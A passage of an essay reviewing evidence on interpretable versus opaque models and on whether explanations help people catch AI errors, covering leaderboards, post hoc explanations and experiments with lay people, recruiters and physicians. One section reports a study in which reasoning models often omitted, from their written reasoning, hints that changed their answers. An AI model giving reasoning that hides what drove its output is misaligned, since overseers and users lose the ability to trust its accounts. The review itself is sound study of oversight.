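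Other tables give a less comfortable answer. *TabArena* (2025) set up a running contest between methods for tabular data. On its first leaderboard, a tuned neural network and boosted trees (large collections of trees, each correcting the errors of the last) were close together, and the pretrained model TabPFN v2 trailed both. By October 2026, pretrained models held the top ten places. *TabAbax* (2026) prints that later leaderboard, which covers 51 datasets and 99 methods. Four of its rows show how far the field has moved:

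| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating | Average gap in error to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network, opaque | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees, opaque | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 949 | 34.6% |

Elo ratings summarise how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. XGBoost should therefore beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on nearly all of them. The last column shows by how much the EBM loses. For example, removing 21% of the remaining error from an EBM with an area under the curve of 0.840 would raise that area to about 0.874.

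Rudin's 2018 claim compared interpretable models with boosted trees and the neural networks of the time. The claim still roughly holds for additive models against boosted trees, especially on yes-or-no predictions, where the EBM trails the best method by only about two points more than XGBoost does. It does not hold, on average, against the pretrained models of 2026.

The heart survey can't support that claim, because TabICL is an early model of this kind that now ranks below XGBoost on the leaderboard. A newer one might do better on the survey too, but I don't expect much improvement. Ten very different models finished within 0.0045 of each other, which suggests that the survey's answers contain little more predictive information. *TabAbax* also warns that its developers filtered weak-signal, noisy tasks out of its training data, and that many real datasets are like those tasks. Predicting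 reoffending or future illness probably involves such data.

An additive model gives each fact the same points regardless of the other facts, except for the pairs it has tables for. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. A small tree can represent only a few such combinations.

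A hospital therefore has to measure the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models on its own task. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A stricter version would forbid the opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well.

### Additive models are not points scores

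Most of the evidence for equal accuracy comes from additive models, which are much too large for a clinician to work out at the bedside. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that on 24 real datasets the EBM had an average area under the curve of 0.9080, against 0.9094 for the boosted-tree program LightGBM, but used an average of 2,278 components. Rule-based models with roughly 100 components trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points, averaged over these datasets and 16 synthetic ones.

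CHA2DS2-VA has seven items. A person can look up one patient's points in an EBM and check the addition, which is far more than a neural network allows, but nobody can keep 2,000 components in mind. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but deny that interpretable models in general do. Their denial holds only if "interpretable" covers more than scores a person can add up by hand. A true points score will probably lose a little accuracy on noisy medical data and more elsewhere.

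The loss may also be uneven across cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a system for allocating donor kidneys that uses interpretable rules to decide 93.5% of cases. The system was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher. About two thirds of that increase came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one of the system's two interpretable models would certify. These kidneys were also harder for XGBoost. They are good candidates for closer review by a clinician who has time for a few cases, which might recover some of the loss.

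### Bell's test of accuracy and understanding

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both sides of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One task was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect.

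Models with nearly equal overall accuracy can differ more on the cases an agency acts on. In both the housing and student settings, the best opaque model had an overall accuracy of 0.89 and the best interpretable one 0.88. But assessors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so the share of expensive houses in the top-ranked quarter matters more. That share was about 85% for XGBoost and about 78% for the best interpretable model, a decision tree. With some 21,600 houses in the data, the difference amounts to nearly 380 more useful visits. For the students, where tutoring was also limited to a quarter, the two kinds of model tied at 77%.

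The team then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model, guessed what each model would predict for a given student or house, and named its most important input. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree named the input at the top, whether or not it mattered most.

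This fairly challenges the assumption that people understand a model because it belongs to a readable family. It is less relevant to giving up interpretability for accuracy. The opaque model in the user study was a random forest, which was right on 78% of the top-ranked houses, the same as the tree, so participants never worked with the model that had the accuracy advantage. They also all received a summary of which inputs mattered most overall, which is often enough to guess a prediction. In neither task did participants have to catch a wrong prediction, such as one based on a miscopied blood pressure. Experiments on advice can test whether explanations help people do that.

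### The asthma rule

Accuracy figures can also hide what a model has learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

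In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their death rate. The researchers turned down the neural network because it had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to pneumonia records, and the asthma effect appeared as a separate term that a doctor could spot and remove.

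A test on held-back records would not have revealed the mistake, because those patients had also received intensive care. Correcting the model would probably have lowered its score slightly on such a test. This weakens any argument based on an accuracy lead of a point or two, because part of that lead may come from patterns that vanish or do harm once people act on the predictions.

The example proves less than people sometimes claim, because someone still had to read the rule and know enough medicine to distrust it. A developer who suspects that an opaque model mishandles asthma can also test it by changing that one entry and checking whether the prediction changes. The readable model has the advantage when nobody has thought of the problem beforehand.

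### Images, sound and text

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and free text. A single pixel or word means little on its own, so it can't usefully be given points. A person or another model must turn a photograph into named findings before a points score can use it. For this reason, no single figure captures the gap on images. The stroke study in Kerala gives a rough idea of the gap for one task, but its network's lead over a regression on clinical facts is based on only ten strokes.

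Rudin and colleagues also maintain that researchers can build interpretable networks for images without losing accuracy. Their main example is a network that recognises birds by finding parts of a photograph that resemble parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they derive from. A person can look at the matched parts and check the sum, but nobody can follow how the neural network calculates each similarity.

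Developers have made the same compromise in models for tabular data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) rebuilds the last stage of a pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The rebuilt model's accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of TabICL's. A clinician could see which past patients counted and how heavily, but not why the network rated them as similar. The earlier stages of all these models remain obscure. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside one of these models but says that researchers still understand very little about how such models reach a prediction.

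Partly interpretable networks can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones, and they let a user check more. But they do not meet the standard that the stroke score meets.

### Why an explanation afterwards is not enough

If the opaque model is more accurate, a hospital might keep it and add a post hoc explanation, which can help developers find faults. Rudin describes a chest x-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" on the image, which identified the equipment rather than the illness. She grants that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

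Rudin objects that no such explanation can be completely faithful. If it reproduced the model's whole calculation, nobody would need the original model. A simpler account must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. It may also match the model's outputs while describing a different calculation. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, an approximation that includes race could still predict its scores well.

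The objection is strongest against simple copies of a whole model. A statement about one case can be exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the model can verify the statement "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan." SHAP is a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* points out that a program can also calculate SHAP values exactly for models built from trees.

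An exact SHAP value may still mislead. Suppose a model raises a patient's predicted risk by 40 points only when two facts are both true. If the baseline is a patient for whom neither is true, SHAP assigns 20 points to each fact. A doctor might then expect the predicted risk to fall by 20 points if one fact turned out to be false, but it would fall by 40.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested the faithfulness of explanation methods by applying them to the EBM, whose true ranking of inputs anyone can read from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. Another common method, LIME, stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used. The ten inputs it ranked highest included only about six of the true top ten. These scores compare rankings over the whole population, so they don't measure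 how often an explanation for one person is misleading.

Another problem is that researchers disagree on how to score heat maps over images. One test deletes the highlighted areas and another adds them to a blank image, and both measure how fast the prediction changes. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* used both tests on two models for skin disease. For one model, the maps were less faithful for some skin tones than for others, and which skin tones these were depended on the test. Even a faithful map shows only which parts of an image the network used. Rudin reproduces two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

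Language models give more persuasive explanations because they write out their reasons in ordinary prose, but that prose is another output of the opaque model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a reader still can't tell from the prose alone whether it describes what actually led to the advice. A model swayed by a stray note in a patient's file could justify its advice by the patient's age and blood pressure, and every statement in the justification could be true.

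Someone deciding whether to override also needs to know what the model leaves out. The stroke score, for example, gives no points for the heart-muscle disease. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. An explanation that lists only the factors behind a score won't mention the omission.

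## Laboratory experiments on explained advice

The argument that a slightly less accurate interpretable model can lead to more accurate final decisions depends on people being better at judging when to override a model whose calculation they can follow. Researchers have looked for this effect in experiments, mostly online, in which volunteers work through the same cases with different kinds of help. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can compare the accuracy of the people alone, the model alone and the people with the model, which few hospitals or courts can do.

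### Augmentation without synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result by Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average assisted person scores higher than about 74% of unassisted people. A human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

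Results varied widely across the experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the model performed better alone. People who outperformed the model did better still when they worked with it (g = 0.46 relative to people alone). Giving people the final decision lowered accuracy when the model was better at the task (g = −0.54 relative to the model alone).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for two tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time in each. Participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so together they did worse than the model alone. On photographs of birds, participants were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model, which was better than either did alone.

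The override formula bounds the share of these participants' overrides that were right. In 100 hotel reviews, the model made 27 errors, and the overrides reduced the number of right answers by four. Even if participants corrected all 27 errors, they must have changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, so at most 47% of their overrides were right. In 100 bird photographs, the overrides added 17 right answers. Participants could have corrected at most 27 errors, so they changed at most ten right answers to wrong ones, and at least 73% of their overrides were right, excluding any that replaced one wrong answer with another.

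Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a model. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the human having the final decision. A human who is better than the model can ignore weak advice without losing accuracy, while one who is worse has to follow the model nearly all the time to match it. The models in these experiments also date from mid-2023 or earlier. Newer models beat people at more tasks, so a human decider now lowers accuracy on more tasks, unless people have since become better at using advice.

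### What an explanation adds to the advice

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that offered explanations and experiments that didn't. This is a weak test, because the experiments differed in many other ways. In a better test, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) compared people who received explained advice with people in the same experiment who received the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 on the same scale. If individual accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points, this gain is less than one percentage point.

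Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, and the lower figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag also found no significant difference in gain between explanations that showed which facts mattered most, those that gave similar past cases, and those that described how the facts would have to change to produce another prediction.

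Most of these studies used post hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about models that people can follow in full. They are more direct evidence against adding explanations to an opaque network in the hope that clinicians will catch its errors. On average, adding explanations has barely improved accuracy in yes-or-no decisions.

### A visible model and a hidden one

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing interpretability itself, because it used one kind of model and varied whether people could see how it calculated its predictions. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment and a price predicted by a weighted sum, but only some saw the weights. The sum used either all eight facts or just two, floor area and the number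 of bathrooms. The team chose test apartments so that the two versions gave the same rounded price in nearly every case.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in it than people had in the hidden eight-fact model. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. In all groups, people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's prices unchanged.

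The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model was bound to get wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the predicted price less than people who could not.

This surprised the researchers, who ran three more experiments, for a total of 3,800 participants:

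- In the second, they cut all prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people. The visible model again made people worse at correcting the error.
- In the third, people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they learned that a model existed. The difference between the visible and hidden models disappeared.
- In the fourth, some people saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people with the visible model again corrected less. With it, both groups corrected more and the difference between them was no longer significant.

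Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the displayed weights probably distracted people from the apartment. They also suspect that people who could predict the model's inflated price stayed close to it in their own estimates. People who were not shown the weights wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would give a lower price. This guess may have pulled their own estimates in the right direction.

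The result with the warning weakens the case for interpretability the most. These participants all knew what was odd about the apartment, and half of them could also see that the model ignored it, yet that half did no better than the rest. The clinician who notices that cardiomyopathy is missing from the stroke score is supposed to benefit from this kind of knowledge. Unlike the participants, someone trained in cardiology knows which way the missing fact should move the risk and roughly how far. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that seeing a model's weights makes overrides more accurate.

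Readability did help the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the model's weights and looking for a value that would cause an error. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in a similar way. Both groups had time to study their models before anyone used them on a case.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a small average effect that hid larger effects cancelling each other out. They had noticed that earlier studies credited explanations with improving human decisions in settings where the model would have done better alone. They therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate, which leaves more room for the two together to outperform either alone. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books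 were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Another group also saw the words that had most influenced the recommendation, and they were right 88% of the time. The difference between these two groups could easily be chance.

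On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its advice in general. In terms of the override formula, *d* fell, but *r* did not rise enough to produce a gain. This fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law questions, in which the main problem was following the model in the wrong cases.

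Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by about five points when the model was wrong. Most people could answer those cases correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues think people may have become wary of the model after seeing such obvious mistakes.

Poor explanations could account for the disappointing results, so the team also had a human expert highlight the most informative phrases. This did not significantly improve accuracy, nor did showing arguments for both answers when the model was unsure. An earlier pilot had used a logistic regression, with highlights taken directly from its weights. People followed its wrong recommendations more often when they saw the highlights, so the problem can occur even when explanations are faithful.

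The confidence figure's success is consistent with Varshney's theorem, which supports telling people how strong the model's evidence is. But every assisted group in the experiment saw the figure, so its benefit can't be separated from that of having a second opinion. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of confidence figures across all the studies they collected.

### Whether people can check the answer

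Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, later proposed a general account of these failures in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. For example, anyone can check a line drawn through a maze by tracing it to the exit, without knowing how the computer found it. Highlighted words in a review give little help with verification. They show what may have moved the model towards "positive", but the reader still has to read the whole review to check that label.

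Verification also has to be worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer easy to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when they stood to earn more from a correct answer. On this view, someone who skips an explanation may be making a sensible choice, because reading it would take about as much effort as solving the problem.

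The account can explain why the same kind of help works in one task and fails in another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with two kinds of puzzle. In the visual puzzles, a group of 27 people chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though it did not improve their accuracy.

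A second group of 100 people solved visual puzzles with a bare answer, a written explanation, a heat map, a set of probabilities or no help. All four kinds of help raised accuracy, but none of the other three was significantly better than the bare answer.

The results were very different on questions of verbal logic, again from the law school test. The researchers picked questions on which the model was right 60% of the time and assigned 20 people to each kind of help. Their published rates give these totals:

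| Per 100 questions | Model errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 11 | 22.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 14 | 27 | 47 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 14.5 | 19 | 55.5 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 19 | 6.5 | 72.5 |

With the language model's explanations, people corrected more errors and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model alone. Defenders of explanation hope for this pattern, and the difference is large. But each group was small and answered only ten questions, and the study had no unaided group to measure the participants' own ability. Even with the best explanations, participants missed more than half of the model's errors.

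A reader can check a written argument about a logic question by comparing each step with the text of the question, and a bad step may show that the answer is wrong. This works whether or not the argument describes how the model reached its answer. It is harder to say why the experts' explanations failed, since they were arguments too. Cohen and colleagues took them from an experiment by Bansal's team, which had cut them to at most two sentences and had written a supporting argument for every wrong answer. They may have been too short to check, or too persuasive.

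Some decisions allow a more direct check against the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a system that labelled factual claims as true or false. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. In all conditions, they named these documents as their most useful source. They used the documents less often when the system also offered a written explanation, but returned to them if the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

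In the pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and several of those they observed read the documents and largely ignored the system. The team then changed the question to whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. People who can answer a question themselves may have little use for advice, even when it is explained.

A clinician cannot check a predicted stroke risk this way, and even a points score lets the clinician verify only the recorded facts and the sum. None of these experiments included a planted false entry, like the blood pressure reading from another patient's chart, so they do not show how often people would catch one.

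### Getting people to look

An explanation can only help people who read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the model's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

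In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer, and about 87% missed it. The researchers admit that this was a poor test of diligence, because the model agreed with every participant's first choice in that case, which gave them little reason to keep reading. Across the study, participants spent about 46% less time on suggestions that agreed with them.

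That saves effort, but agreement with the model was weak evidence that an answer was right, because participants saw the same table of facts that the model used. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after the model's suggestion, which was no better than the model's own accuracy of 73% (11 of 15 cases).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Two groups saw the advice and explanation at once. Of three other groups, one had to make its own choice first, another had to wait 30 seconds, and the third had to click a button to ask for advice. The team borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses serve the same purpose.

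Taken together, the obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing explained advice at once, but people still accepted some wrong advice in cases where they would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, so the designs may be least helpful to people who are least inclined to check the advice.

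Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the advice also removed the harm caused by the visible model in the apartment experiments. But Spillner's participants also made a first choice, and they still rushed through many of the explanations. Making a first judgement gets people to look at the case, but it does not necessarily get them to look at the reasons for the advice.

The low ratings suggest that questionnaires are a poor way to judge these tools. In Bansal's beer-review experiment, too, 70% of participants who saw the expert's highlights called the assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw only a recommendation and its confidence, although the first group was no more accurate. A hospital that surveyed its staff would probably choose the display they found more pleasant, even if it didn't improve their accuracy.

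### Learning from outcomes

People could also learn where a model fails by seeing how its advice turns out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

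When participants had explanations, the results differed sharply by whether they also had feedback. Experiments with explanations but no feedback had a g of −0.31 against the better party alone. With both, g was 0.30, though plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations draw attention to features of a case, and feedback then teaches people which of those features signal a mistake.

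None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Those that offered it may also have had easier tasks, more suitable models or more knowledgeable participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for other known differences one at a time, and the direction of the result held. This makes it less likely that those differences explain the result, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, so a few unusual experiments could have a large influence.

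Bansal's experiment shows how the pattern could arise even if explanations contribute nothing. All participants learned the right answer after every case. Those who saw explanations achieved synergy, but those who saw only a confidence figure did just as well. An analyst who looked only at the first group might credit the combination of explanations and feedback.

Daehwan Ahn and colleagues varied interpretability and outcome feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024). Feedback had a larger and more reliable effect on trust than interpretability did, but neither changed performance much. This supports the idea that people judge an adviser more by its record than by its reasons. It also suggests that a hospital could raise trust and see little improvement in decisions.

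Feedback is much more useful for some tasks than for others. Someone labeling beer reviews can see the right answer at once and apply the lesson seconds later. A clinician who sees a predicted stroke risk of 5% learns almost nothing about whether it was correct if the patient has no stroke that year. A hospital could pool results from thousands of patients and tell its staff which kinds of case the model handles badly, but that would replace individual experience with statistics, and the experiments above did not test it.

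### Participants with nothing to add

Most participants in these experiments knew nothing about the case beyond what was on the screen. In the apartment study, people saw six facts that the smaller model did not use, but adding those facts to the model improved its accuracy by almost nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people handle advice than of what an experienced professional could contribute.

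Lay participants may also lack the knowledge that makes an explanation informative, such as the medical knowledge that made the asthma rule look suspicious. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants, so professionals would not necessarily do better.

The errors were also unusually common. The researchers chose cases so that Cohen's model was wrong in 40% of them and Bansal's in 16% of the reviews. People who meet an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, but someone who uses a tool that is right 95% of the time may go days without seeing an obvious mistake. A session of 30 cases can't reproduce the habits that form over months. It also can't reproduce the fear of harming a patient or of answering for a mistake, since participants stood to lose a small bonus at most.

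### Recruiters with better advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether more accurate advice makes professionals careless, using a task closer to their own work. In theory, because checking a case takes effort, people check only if the advice is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose they check only when the risk of error exceeds 20%, and checking always reveals the right answer. If all of a model's recommendations are equally reliable, people will check every recommendation from a model that is right 75% of the time, and always decide correctly. They will check nothing from a model that is right 85% of the time, so they will be right only 85% of the time.

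In the experiment, 181 hired recruiters tried to pick out job applicants with strong mathematical ability, which a separate test had measured. Some recruiters had no model. Others had a model that was right in about 75%, about 85% or nearly all cases, and they knew how accurate theirs was. None of the models explained its advice. Recruiters received feedback on their first 12 applications, and the main results come from the next 32.

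Recruiters without a model spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 85% model spent slightly less, and those with the 75% model spent about 30 seconds. More reliable advice went with less time spent checking, although the number of sections that recruiters opened in each application did not differ significantly.

The difference in accuracy is much less certain than the paper's title implies. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a model. The 85% model raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the 75% model by 3.1, and that one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The difference came closer to statistical significance on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence.

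Recruiters with the 75% model did about as well as the model alone, but those with the 85% model did more than ten points worse than theirs. They would have been right in about 85% of cases if they had accepted every recommendation. Instead they rejected roughly a quarter of them, and by the override formula only about three in ten of those rejections were right. The theory assumes that effort leads to the correct answer, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked without advice.

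## Experiments with physicians

Physicians might use advice better than Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, because they have years of training in the task and know the harm a mistake can do. Experiments with physicians can show whether trained professionals notice wrong advice and whether an explanation helps them notice it.

Nearly all the advice in these experiments comes from neural networks or language models, some with post hoc explanations. None comes from a points score that the physician could work through alone. The results therefore apply directly to opaque models with explanations and only indirectly to interpretable ones.

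### Planted errors

In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch a diagnostic model's errors by deliberately biasing the model. They asked hundreds of clinicians to use it on written cases of patients in hospital with acute breathing problems. The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven percentage points, and Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* notes that explanations did not prevent the drop.

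Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial with a chatbot in Pakistan in mid-2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment.

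The physicians' first-choice diagnoses better indicate how many errors got through. These were right in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on cases without errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in accuracy was probably larger among those who read the flawed recommendations.

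The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. A tool that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy, though such frequent errors should have made the physicians more suspicious.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points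 higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The paper calls the coloured light a nudge, but it is also a second opinion from three other models. It shows physicians which recommendations to doubt without explaining any of them, an approach broadly in line with Varshney's theorem. The light may work less well outside the experiment, where ChatGPT's errors arise naturally. Models trained on similar text are more likely to share those errors than to repeat a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer.

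### A model that gets worse

A study published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether 48 physicians would notice that a model helping them classify heart sounds had become less reliable. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the researchers lowered the model's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

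In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians could answer correctly only by overriding the model. They rejected its advice more often than not, yet most did not report that anything had changed. They may have seen each wrong recommendation as a separate disagreement about one patient. A hospital that relies on its physicians to report a failing model could go a long time without learning of the failure. Neely suggests that organisations should insert known errors into the cases and measure how often reviewers catch them.

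Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the model's. Buçinca's team had used a similar measure, among others, to reduce overreliance in lay people. In this study it did not improve performance, and in the last block the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the model's answer first. With only 48 participants, much of that gap may be due to chance. The experiment was also artificial, since 38% of the participants were still in training and few real models fail so abruptly. Still, it does not support the idea that making physicians judge first is enough to protect them from a broken tool.

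### Skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation with predictions that had no explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Its 623 lay participants each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model classified ten of the 12 correctly. All participants saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a paragraph by the language model GPT-4V explaining the prediction.

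Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the model, which was less than the model's own 83.3%. The gain depended on the type of help:

| Help for lay people | Change when the model was right | Change when the model was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
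| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a kind of help improved decisions when the model was right, the more it harmed them when the model was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people more willing to accept any advice, as in Bansal's experiment. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation improved decisions by 4.8 points when the model was right and worsened them by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, adding the explanation would make decisions worse on average with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

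GPT-4V wrote its paragraphs after a different network had made the diagnosis, so each paragraph supported that diagnosis whether or not it was correct. When the network misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. That description of the photograph was plausible, and it persuaded people without medical training.

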